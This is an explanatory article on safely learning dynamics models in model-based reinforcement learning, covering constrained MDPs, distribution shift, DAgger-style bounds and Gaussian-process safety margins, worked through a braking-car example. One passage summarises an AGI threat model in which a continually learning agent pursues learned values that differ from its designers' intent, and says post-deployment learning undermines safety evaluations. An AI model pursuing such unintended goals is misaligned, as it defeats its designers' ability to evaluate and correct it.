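# Safe learning of dynamics models in model-based reinforcement learning: online data, model selection and the choice of loss

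## What is a learned dynamics model, and what does it mean to learn one safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or program, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of its surroundings, or a probability distribution over next states, from the current state and the agent's action. The agent then uses those predictions to choose its actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, lists self-driving vehicles, aerial delivery and mobile robot arms among the applications. Engineers seldom know the full dynamics of such machines. For example, the distribution of weight in a parcel changes how the robot carrying it moves.

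The agent has to act to collect the data that makes its model accurate. Early on the model is poor, so an action the model predicts is harmless can wreck the robot or injure someone nearby. Learning a dynamics model safely means keeping such harm within a stated limit from the first action onwards, while collecting enough data to improve the model.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. At time $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and picks action $a_t$. The transition rule then produces the next state,

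$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is random noise, and the agent receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

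where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Control engineers have solved problems of this form for decades, but they normally start with a known $f$. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on learning in robots, Berkenkamp (2019) considers not knowing $f$ the key difference between reinforcement learning and optimal control. Model-free methods use experience to adjust the policy, or estimates of each state's value, without estimating $f$. Model-based methods estimate $f$ and plan with the estimate.

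A car that must brake before a wall makes a small example, and it will return throughout. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the wall, and the action is to brake or to keep driving. The car earns more reward the sooner it comes to rest near the wall, so braking late pays. On a level road, full braking slows the car at a rate of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and $g$ = 9.8 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. From speed $v$ the car therefore needs a stopping distance of

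$$\frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}.$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the braking distance is 29.2 m if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.7, and 40.8 m if it is 0.5. The agent does not know $\mu$, so its dynamics model amounts to an estimate of it. If the estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, a car that starts to brake 29.2 m from the wall hits it at 10.7 m/s, more than half its original speed.

### The learning loop and its three choices

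Model-based learning repeats three steps. The agent acts for a while under its current policy and records each transition as a triple of state, action and next state. It fits the dynamics model to all the records so far. Then it uses the new model to improve the policy, either by training the policy on simulated experience or by planning afresh at each step. In the car example, every tenth of a second of full braking yields one record, in which the speed drops by 0.69 m/s if the friction coefficient is 0.7 and by 0.49 m/s if it is 0.5.

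Control engineers have often preferred to identify the system first and then design a controller for it. Berkenkamp gives two reasons for merging these stages. The agent earns little reward during a separate identification stage, and it has to learn the dynamics everywhere, including in states that the task never visits. When the stages are merged, the data arrive online, meaning that each new observation depends on actions the agent chose based on earlier ones.

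In round $n$ of the loop, the fitting step solves a problem of the form

$$\hat f_n = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D_n} \ell\big(f(s,a),\, s'\big).$$

We can choose three things in this expression. The model class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of dynamics models the learner can represent, $D_n$ is the data, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad it is to predict $f(s,a)$ when the next state was $s'$.

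The model class, the data and the loss can each cause a crash by themselves. If the model class allows only a constant friction coefficient, but real friction falls as speed rises, then no model in the class is right at every speed. If all the data come from gentle stops at low speed, the model can fit them very well and still be wrong about a hard stop at 20 m/s, a problem called distribution shift. The loss matters because errors of the same size can have different consequences. On a road with a true friction coefficient of 0.6, the car needs 34.0 m to stop from that speed. The squared error in friction is the same for estimates of 0.5 and 0.7, but with 0.5 the car brakes early and stops 6.8 m short of the wall, while with 0.7 it brakes too late and hits the wall.

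### Ignorance and randomness

Two kinds of uncertainty limit how accurately the agent can predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. The road has some definite friction that the agent has not yet measured, and more braking reduces this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself. Gusts of wind and loose gravel would make two stops from the same speed end in slightly different places even if the agent knew $\mu$ exactly. Berkenkamp describes the difference through a repeated experiment in which noise alone produces two different trajectories from the same starting state.

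The difference matters for safety because the car always needs a margin for randomness, but it can give up the extra margin it keeps for ignorance as it collects data. If the model outputs only one best guess, the agent can't tell how much of the margin it may drop. Most methods for safe learning therefore use models that also estimate their own epistemic uncertainty.

### What counts as safe

The reward alone is an awkward place to express safety, since a large enough gain in speed could outweigh an occasional crash. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second function, the safety cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$ on it. The agent now maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to

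$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified industrial process. The agent must steer the process to a target region, and the cost function heavily penalizes any step that takes the temperature above a fixed maximum. According to the survey, the formulation provides "only statistical safety guarantees", because the limit applies to an expected value.

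The protection an expected value offers depends on what is averaged. Berkenkamp warns that a system can meet a requirement on expected safety and still violate the underlying constraint frequently. Suppose the friction varies at random from day to day, 0.7 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half, and the car always starts braking 40 m from the wall. It stops with 10.8 m to spare when the friction is 0.7, but would need another 0.8 m when it is 0.5. The average margin is 5 m, yet the car hits the wall on half the days.

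This failure disappears if the cost only counts crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the probability of reaching an unsafe state equals the expected cumulative cost if the cost is one on entry to that state and zero otherwise. A problem with a limit on the probability of failure, known as a chance constraint, can therefore be written as a constrained MDP with the permitted probability as its limit $d$. Good runs can no longer offset bad ones, but the constraint still allows some crashes. With a limit of 0.01 per run, a car that makes 1,000 practice runs may hit the wall ten times on average.

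Some requirements are stricter than a limit on average cost. One requires the accumulated cost of a run to stay below the threshold with probability 1, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states formally. Another requires the agent to respect a cost threshold at every time step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates this per-step form with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

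Brunke and colleagues group safety requirements into three levels. At the highest level, the system satisfies every constraint at all times. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the design only encourages safe behaviour, through a penalty for violations or a limit on expected cost. For the middle level, a probability per step is a much weaker guarantee than the same probability for a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps is free of violations only about 37% of the time.

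An agent that is still learning about a noisy environment can rarely be certain of avoiding violations. From here on, a hard safety constraint therefore means a requirement that no violation occur at any time, including during training, except with a small stated probability. Some published guarantees sound similar but are weaker. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, guarantees with high probability that every policy the agent executes during learning keeps its expected cost under the limit. The high probability refers to randomness in the learning process, but the expected cost is still an average over trajectories, and the paper states that a single trajectory may exceed the limit.

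### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

All of these requirements can apply to the final policy, to every policy the agent uses during training, or to both. Applying them only to the final policy is enough for an agent that trains in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not for one that trains on real hardware. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* notes that standard algorithms for constrained MDPs do not necessarily ensure safety during training. Such an algorithm could crash many cars during training and still return a policy that satisfies its constraint.

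The trouble comes from exploration, in which the agent tries actions that look worse than the best known one in order to learn from them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, their research agenda on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that the agent by definition does not understand the consequences of such actions well. The worst outcome in a video game is a lost score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. Common exploration rules don't account for this danger. Some pick actions at random, and others assume that untried actions will turn out well. Designers can hard-code an escape manoeuvre for each danger they foresee. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when the dangers are few and known in advance, but they doubt that it would work for an agent in charge of a power grid.

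Berkenkamp sketches what a safe learner would do instead, using the example of a flying robot. At first the robot only hovers. Once it has learned something about its own dynamics from hovering, it flies slowly enough to stop in time whenever it detects an obstacle. It flies fast only when the data support it. The car can learn the same way by practising its first stops at low speed or far from the wall.

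Even the first cautious action requires some prior knowledge. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. They write the true dynamics as the sum of a known part and an unknown part that the agent has to learn. For the car, the known part is the braking formula, and a lower limit on friction must also be known in advance. If the limit is 0.5, the car can safely begin by braking 40.8 m from the wall. Without a limit, no distance is guaranteed to be safe, and the car has no braking data yet to derive a limit from. Once the agent has data, it can narrow the range of plausible values to a confidence set, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability.

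### Ignorance of the world and mistaken goals

An agent can also do harm even when it predicts the world correctly. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that the agent causes harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The designer may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Or the objective may be right, but the agent decides badly because its data are poor or its model is not expressive enough. In their example, an office-cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, which is a fault in the objective. It might also experiment with mopping techniques and put a wet mop into an electrical socket because it did not know what would happen.

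Berkenkamp makes the same distinction and gives a test for it: harm from a wrong objective would persist even if the agent had a perfect model. A car rewarded for speed and not penalized for crashing will hit the wall however accurate its model of the road is. Learning the dynamics safely addresses only the other case, in which the designers can state what counts as harm but the agent cannot yet predict which actions lead to it.

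AI safety researchers are interested in the subject partly because future systems may never stop learning. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Steven Byrnes (2021) expects artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities, to be a model-based reinforcement learning agent. Its world model, value estimates and planner would all keep updating after deployment. He considers continued updating unavoidable because the system could not otherwise learn an idea in one conversation and use it from then on. Such an agent would have no finished policy to certify, so any safety guarantee would have to hold during learning.

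The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers freeze today's large language models before they are tested, so that the released system is the same as the tested one. A system that kept learning in use would gradually diverge from the one that passed the tests. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, says that updating a model's weights after deployment is still at the research stage, but that memory features that change a model's behaviour are already widely used.

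Byrnes, though, most fears harm from his agent's learned values. He expects these to differ from what its designers intended, and a more accurate world model would only make the agent better at pursuing them.

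## Why can a model that fits its data still lead to unsafe actions?

A dynamics model can predict nearly every transition in its training data correctly and still produce a policy that crashes. Low training error only shows that the model predicts well one step ahead, for the states and actions in the data. A planner applies the model in other states, chains its predictions over many steps, and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and each of these can turn a small error into a serious one.

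### Distribution shift

The exploration distribution determines how often each state and action appears in the training data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the policy computed from a model usually visits different states from the policy that gathered the data. In their simulated helicopter example, a model fitted to an expert's flights is accurate near the expert's trajectory, but the new policy leaves that trajectory and reaches states where the model is inaccurate, so it controls the helicopter poorly.

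Other kinds of machine learning also do worse when test data differ from training data. In model-based reinforcement learning, the learner causes the difference, because a new model leads to a new policy, which leads to new states. Control engineers, who call fitting such models system identification, have long tried to collect data that sufficiently cover all the states and actions. Ross and Bagnell object that the guarantees for this approach assume the model class contains the true system.

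With a misspecified model class, the best fit depends on where the data come from. If the car's model has a constant friction coefficient but real friction falls with speed, data from a thousand additional gentle stops only reduce the uncertainty around an estimate that is too high for a hard stop.

### Compounding errors

To plan ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. Suppose a car brakes fully from 20 m/s on a road where the true friction coefficient is 0.6, but the model's estimate is 0.7. After one step of a tenth of a second, the predicted speed is off by only 0.1 m/s. After 29 steps, the model predicts that the car has almost stopped, while the real car is still moving at 2.9 m/s and has travelled 4.1 m further than predicted.

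In this example the errors only add up, but an early error can also cause later ones if it produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Talvitie demonstrates this in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* with a toy game called Mini-Golf. The agent sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 3 pixels and has to hit a ball at the right moment, so that a sliding cover carries it over a pit. The model predicts each pixel from a patch of pixels around it in the last two images. A patch 9 pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but a 7-pixel patch doesn't always show whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall.

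Because of that small gap, the model eventually puts a stray black pixel next to the ball. The real game never shows such an image, so the training data contain no examples of what should follow, and more stray pixels appear until the picture is meaningless. The planner evaluated each action by simulating 50 possible futures of up to 80 steps. With the narrower model, it played no better than an agent acting at random.

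Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, adds training examples whose input contains the model's own flawed images and whose target is the true next image. The retrained model still produces the first stray pixel, but it now predicts that lone black pixels turn white. The agent then played almost perfectly, although the model's one-step predictions were no more accurate than before, and in one variant much less accurate. The remedy assumes a deterministic environment. If the outcome depended on a coin toss, the real coin could land heads while the simulated one landed tails, and the extra training would teach the model that tails turn into heads.

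### Exploitation of model errors

A plan can score well under the model because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the car can choose among several lanes, all with a true friction coefficient of 0.6, and the model's estimates for them scatter evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. The errors average to zero across the lanes, but the planner picks the lane with the estimate of 0.7 because the model predicts that the car can brake latest there, and the car hits the wall at about 7.5 m/s. The more options a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one for which the model's prediction is badly wrong.

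Ross and Bagnell explain how planning with a learned model makes distribution shift worse. The model is least reliable where data are sparse, and in some of those regions it will greatly underestimate the cost. The planner then steers the agent towards the regions where the cost is underestimated. Where the model overestimates the cost, the agent tends to stay away, which lowers performance but rarely causes a crash.

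### A bound on the cost of model error

Ross and Bagnell turn these observations into a bound for a simple method they call Batch. Batch draws transitions from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, fits the best model in the class, plans with that model and runs the resulting policy $\hat\pi$. Ross and Bagnell count costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For any comparison policy $\pi'$, such as an expert's,

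$$\text{cost}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{cost}(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c_1 + c_2)\,H\,\varepsilon.$$

The planning error $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the cost of $\hat\pi$ minus the cost of $\pi'$ in the learned model, and a perfect planner brings it to zero or below. The prediction error $\varepsilon$ is the L1 distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the exploration distribution. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. If both the system and the model are deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is twice the share of wrong predictions, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means one wrong prediction in 200.

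The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how far the learned policy and the comparison policy leave the exploration distribution. For the learned policy,

$$c_1 = \sup_{s,a} \frac{D_{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},$$

where $D_{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that $\hat\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ of the real system. A value of 50 means that the learned policy visits some state and action 50 times as often as the data do. The factor $c_2$ is the same ratio for $\pi'$. Finally, $H = \gamma \cdot (\text{cost range})/(1-\gamma)^2$ converts prediction error into total cost.

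The bound follows from a result called the simulation lemma. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, set out the argument. For any policy $\pi$, with true dynamics $P$ and learned model $\hat P$, the lemma gives the gap between its real cost and its cost in the model as

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}\hat V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P(s,a)}\hat V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

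Here $\hat V^\pi(s')$ is the total cost that the model predicts from state $s'$ onwards. We follow the policy through the real system and, at each step, compare the predicted future cost of the real next state with that of the model's predicted next state. The overall gap is the discounted sum of these differences.

We then apply the lemma to both policies. The real cost difference between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$ equals their cost difference in the model, which is the planning error, plus one gap for each policy. Future costs can differ between states by at most the cost range divided by $1-\gamma$, so each gap is at most $H/2$ times the prediction error in the states that the policy visits. We can measure only the error under $\nu$ from the data, and the error in the visited states can be larger by a factor of up to $c_1$ or $c_2$. Adding the two gaps gives the bound.

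To see how useful the bound is, suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Then $H = 0.95/0.05^2 = 380$, and no policy can have a total cost above $1/0.05 = 20$. The table shows the error term $\tfrac{1}{2}(c_1+c_2)H\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| $c_1$ (learned policy) | $c_2$ (comparison policy) | Error term | Highest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 20 |
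| 10 | 1 | 20.9 | 20 |
| 50 | 1 | 96.9 | 20 |

In the last two rows, the bound is too loose to rule anything out, even though the model is wrong only once in 200 predictions. With $c_1 = 50$, the prediction error would have to fall to about 0.0001 to reduce the error term to 1. Longer horizons loosen the bound further, since $H$ grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same model gives an error term of 99 out of a possible 100, even without distribution shift.

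The bound is a little tighter if a crash has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. No state can then have a future cost above 1, so $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 19$ can replace $H$ at $\gamma = 0.95$. With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, the error term is 0.19. Even under these ideal conditions, the bound allows the learned policy to raise the discounted probability of a crash by 19 percentage points.

Ross and Bagnell show that their bound is tight, meaning it holds with equality in some problems. In many others, the outcome will be much better. Talvitie (2016) notes in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bounds on one-step error in effect assume the worst possible loss once the model predicts a wrong state, although some models recover from such errors.

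More data from the same distribution reduce the finite-sample error, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ transitions, but they cannot remove the error from a misspecified model class, which the bound multiplies by the same large factors. No method can avoid $c_2$, since an agent cannot be expected to match a policy that spends its time in states that the data hardly cover. Ross and Bagnell consider $c_1$ the main drawback of Batch. Nobody knows the learned policy before collecting the data, so the safest choice for Batch is often to sample all states and actions uniformly. The factors can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs, which is 10,000 for a small problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions. If the data come from running an existing policy instead, $c_1$ can be arbitrarily large and the new policy arbitrarily worse than the old one.

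### Collecting data with the current policy

Engineers often deal with this problem by trial and error. They fit a model, design a controller, test it on the machine and collect more data where the controller performed badly. Ross and Bagnell turn this practice into an algorithm by adapting DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for imitating experts.

The algorithm starts from an initial model and computes a policy from it. In each round, it collects a batch of transitions, drawing each one with probability ½ from the exploration distribution and otherwise from a run of the current policy in the real system. It adds the batch to all earlier data, refits the model and computes the next policy.

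The refitting step must use a no-regret learner. This is a learner whose average prediction loss over all rounds approaches the loss of the best single model in the class, judged in hindsight. Refitting to all the data so far, with a penalty on complex models, satisfies this condition for many model classes. After $N$ rounds, let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that picks one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each run. Then

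$$\text{cost}(\bar\pi) \;\le\; \text{cost}(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + c_2\,H\,(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{class}} + \bar\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}).$$

The term $\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the average planning error, and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the prediction error of the best model in the class on the combined data of all rounds. The regret term $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The best of the $N$ policies satisfies the same bound.

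The factor $c_1$ disappears because half of each batch comes from the policy whose cost is being bounded. The prediction error on a batch is therefore the average of the error under $\nu$ and the error in the states the current policy visits. The proof of the Batch bound uses the second error plus $c_2$ times the first, and this sum is at most $2c_2$ times the batch error. With $c_2 = 1$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{class}} = 0.01$, the error term approaches 3.8 however much the states the learned policies visit differ from the exploration distribution.

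This guarantee holds even for a misspecified model class, but the class still matters. The model now has to fit a wider range of states, so the best achievable error may be higher than on the expert's data alone. If that error is 0.05, the error term is 19 out of a possible 20. According to Ross and Bagnell, either the algorithm finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits the combined data well and the designers need a better class. With Batch, by contrast, a model can have low training error and still lead to a policy that fails.

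The guarantee is weaker for the last policy in the sequence, which an engineer would naturally want to use. Ross and Bagnell's proof that it performs about as well as the policies do on average assumes that the distribution of states visited by successive policies converges, but they don't guarantee that it will. In their experiments, the last policy usually did well.

### The helicopter experiments

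Ross and Bagnell compared the two methods on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In one task the helicopter had to hover despite random forces and torques. In another it had to fly a "nose-in funnel", circling a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inwards. The learner could only represent linear models, with separate coefficients for each time step in the funnel task. Some hovering runs also delayed the controls by one time step, an effect that no model based on the current state alone can capture. The model class was therefore misspecified, as it would be on a real machine.

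The exploration data came from random variations around the desired trajectory, an expert controller, or the expert controller with noise added to its commands. For hovering, each method collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, each collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. Ross and Bagnell repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds and measured the average total cost on test flights.

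DAgger clearly beat Batch at hovering with all three data sources, and it always performed well eventually. Batch performed well with only one source in each version of the task. DAgger also beat Batch on the funnel with every source. At hovering, it eventually outperformed the expert controller. The expert used a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover position, which became less accurate when noise and delay pushed the helicopter away. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states that the helicopter actually visited.

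An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng collected expert data only in the first round and used the current policy to collect data after that. It improved at first and then plateaued. With rounds of equal size, expert data make up only 2% of the total after 50 rounds, so the learner can fit them poorly if this improves the fit to its own mediocre flights. Ross and Bagnell therefore consider the even split between exploration data and the policy's own data essential.

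### When the planner is weak

The DAgger guarantee includes the average planning error, so it is weak when the planner is poor. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* (Talvitie, 2015) shows that this matters in practice, since planners for complex problems are rarely near-optimal.

Talvitie's 2016 paper shows this failure in Shooter, a game in which a spaceship fires at three targets and earns extra points for hitting a bullseye. The planner tries each possible action in the model, continues with random actions up to a depth of 15 steps, repeats this 50 times and picks the action with the best average result. DAgger performed poorly with this planner even when the bullseyes stood still and the model class contained a perfect model. Talvitie attributes this to the suboptimal planner. His analysis suggests that DAgger, which trains the model on the states the agent visits,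 can produce a model that is accurate in those states but wrong in the others that random play reaches. The planner then ranks actions using those wrong predictions.

Talvitie's variant, DAgger-MC, also collects data by executing the planner's random continuations in the real environment. It performed well when the bullseyes stood still, but when they moved from side to side, the model class no longer contained the true dynamics. This is because a single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. The model's errors compounded until whole targets vanished from the simulated images, and DAgger-MC failed too.

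Adding hallucinated training to DAgger-MC produced a good policy even with moving bullseyes. Talvitie proves that the error on these hallucinated examples bounds the planner's value errors more tightly than ordinary one-step error does, assuming a deterministic environment and simulated continuations whose actions don't depend on the current state, such as random play. He also proves that the combined method learns a perfect model if the model class contains one, but this proof requires a separate model for each step of the simulation. When he used one model for all steps, performance first rose and then collapsed as the training simulations grew longer. Training the model to correct large errors had introduced new ones, such as targets appearing out of nowhere.

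### A cheaper planning step

A strong planner has to find a near-optimal plan in every round, and Vemula and colleagues note that the computation can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. With two actions per step, there are about a million possible 20-step plans. A thorough search also gives the planner more opportunities to exploit errors in the model.

Vemula and colleagues avoid the full search by splitting the cost difference between the learned policy and the comparison policy in another way. Their planner only needs to find a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

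$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\Big[\hat V^{\hat\pi}(s) - \min_a \hat Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\Big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ is the predicted cost of taking action $a$ once and following $\hat\pi$ afterwards. At states from the exploration distribution, in other words, changing a single action should bring little improvement on average. The computation for this grows only polynomially with the horizon. The resulting algorithm, LAMPS (Lazy Model-based Policy Search), otherwise collects data and fits the model as DAgger does.

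On Ross and Bagnell's simulated hovering and manoeuvring benchmark, LAMPS learned a better policy than their method from the same amount of real data, with far fewer calls to the planning routine. It also did better on simulated walking and running tasks, most clearly with a humanoid, and it matched or beat a version of the older approach given twice the computation. Its advantage was also large in a maze where rewards were rare. Vemula and colleagues say LAMPS did better in the maze because it plans only around states from the exploration distribution and so does not exploit errors elsewhere in the model.

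In return, LAMPS depends more heavily on good exploration data. Its bound multiplies the planning error by the coverage factor $c_2$, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound applies that factor only to the model error. If the exploration distribution misses the states that a good policy needs, LAMPS learns and plans in the wrong states. The variant LAMPS-MM also changes the training loss to address objective mismatch, the gap between accurate prediction and good decisions.

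### The price of online data

DAgger, Talvitie's variants and LAMPS all need online data, because only running the current policy shows which states it reaches, but none of them makes collecting those data safe. When the model wrongly predicts that the policy will do well in some region, the algorithm corrects the error by letting the policy go there and recording what happens. If the car's controller relies on the friction estimate of 0.7, the data showing that the lane is more slippery come from hitting the wall. DAgger-MC also takes stretches of random actions in the real environment, which are harmless in a video game but could destroy a helicopter.

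The guarantees do not rule out such accidents. They limit the average cost over all rounds, or the cost of the best policy, and early failures barely affect either. If 10 of 1,000 policies incur the maximum cost of 20, they raise the average by 0.2. The bound on the average is also weak in the early rounds, when the regret term is still large.

The agent also cannot use the bound to check a new policy before running it, because the factor $c_1$ depends on the states that the policy visits in the real system. With an unreliable model, the agent can only discover these states by running the policy. It needs another way to decide which actions it may try, which is the task of safe exploration.

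The helicopter experiments avoided the problem because they ran in a simulator. During training, Ross and Bagnell ended a hovering run whenever the helicopter strayed too far from the hover position, and noted that such an event "would have to be recovered from". On a real helicopter, a pilot or a backup controller would have to take over and bring it back safely.

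## How can an agent gather data safely while its model is still poor?

An agent can act safely on a poor model if it has a reliable bound on each prediction's error. It takes only actions that would be safe even if the error were as large as the bound allows. The data from these actions tighten the bound, which makes more actions available. Berkenkamp and co-authors built such agents using Gaussian process regression, which gives a margin of error with every prediction.

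### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function $f$ as correlated random variables. Any finite set of these values has a joint normal distribution, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. A typical kernel shrinks as the inputs get farther apart, so a measurement gives more information about nearby values than about distant ones.

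Suppose the learner has $n$ measurements $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\lambda^2$. Conditioning the normal distribution on these measurements gives a mean and a variance for every input $x$:

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x).$$

The vector $k_n(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the measured inputs, and the matrix $K_n$ holds those among the measured inputs. The mean $\mu_n(x)$, unrelated to the friction coefficient $\mu$, is a weighted sum of the measurements and serves as the prediction. The variance starts at $k(x,x)$ and falls as data arrive. It depends on where the learner measured, but not on the measured values.

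To learn dynamics, the agent uses a state-action pair as the input $x$ and fits one Gaussian process to each component of the next state. Engineers often already have a rough physical model, in which case the Gaussian process only has to learn that model's error.

For the car, let the input $x$ be the speed in m/s and the unknown function be the difference between the true friction and a prior guess of 0.6. We choose the kernel

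$$k(x,x') = 0.1^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\cdot 5^2}\Big)$$

and a noise level of $\lambda = 0.02$. If the car measures a friction of 0.68 at 5 m/s, the prediction at that speed becomes 0.677 and the standard deviation $\sigma_n$ falls from 0.1 to 0.02. At 20 m/s the prediction is still 0.60 and the standard deviation still 0.1. A fitted constant would have carried the value 0.68 over to the hard stop.

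### From a standard deviation to a guarantee

The standard deviation alone guarantees nothing about a real road, which has one fixed friction curve and not a random one. Safe learning needs a statement about a fixed function: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(x) \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and all } n.$$

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, use a multiplier that, for a single output, is

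$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\big(I + \lambda^{-2}K_n\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The constant $B$ is the bound on a function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains functions built as weighted sums of kernels, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. The squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, which is larger for functions that reach higher values or change faster. A function with norm at most $B$ never exceeds $B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ in absolute value. In the car example, $B = 1$ means that friction lies between 0.5 and 0.7 at every speed, which gives the car the lower limit on friction it needs before its first stop.

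The square root accounts for the noise. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the mutual information between the measurements and the function, which is how much the measurements reveal about the function. It grows with every measurement, but only slowly if the agent keeps measuring in the same place. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the similar formula $\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$. The information capacity $\gamma_n$ is the most that any $n$ measurements could reveal. For common kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

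The table shows the margin $\beta_n\sigma_n(x)$ on the car's friction for $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, if all measurements come from stops at 5 m/s.

| Speed | Margin after 1 measurement ($\beta = 4.5$) | Margin after 100 measurements ($\beta = 5.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | ±0.089 | ±0.010 |
| 6 m/s | ±0.125 | ±0.102 |
| 20 m/s | ±0.453 | ±0.513 |

At 5 m/s the margin shrinks almost ninefold. At 20 m/s it widens, because $\beta_n$ has grown while the standard deviation has stayed the same. Neither margin at 20 m/s is useful, since the norm bound alone limits the deviation to ±0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues prevent this widening by intersecting each new interval with all earlier ones, so an action they have certified as safe stays certified.

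### Why the agent may choose its own data

Textbook confidence intervals usually assume that someone fixed the measuring points in advance, but an agent that learns online chooses them as it goes.

The bound holds even when the agent uses earlier measurements to choose the next one. Part of the error arises because a finite number of measurements would leave $f(x)$ uncertain even without noise, and the norm bound keeps this part below $B\sigma_n(x)$ no matter where the agent has measured. The rest comes from noise. The choice of the next point can depend on all past noise, but the noise in the next measurement still averages zero and is rarely large, whatever came before. For the same reason, a gambler can't gain an advantage in a fair game by varying the stakes. The proof limits the accumulated effect of the noise at all times at once, so the bound also holds if the agent checks its data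 repeatedly and uses it to decide when to stop.

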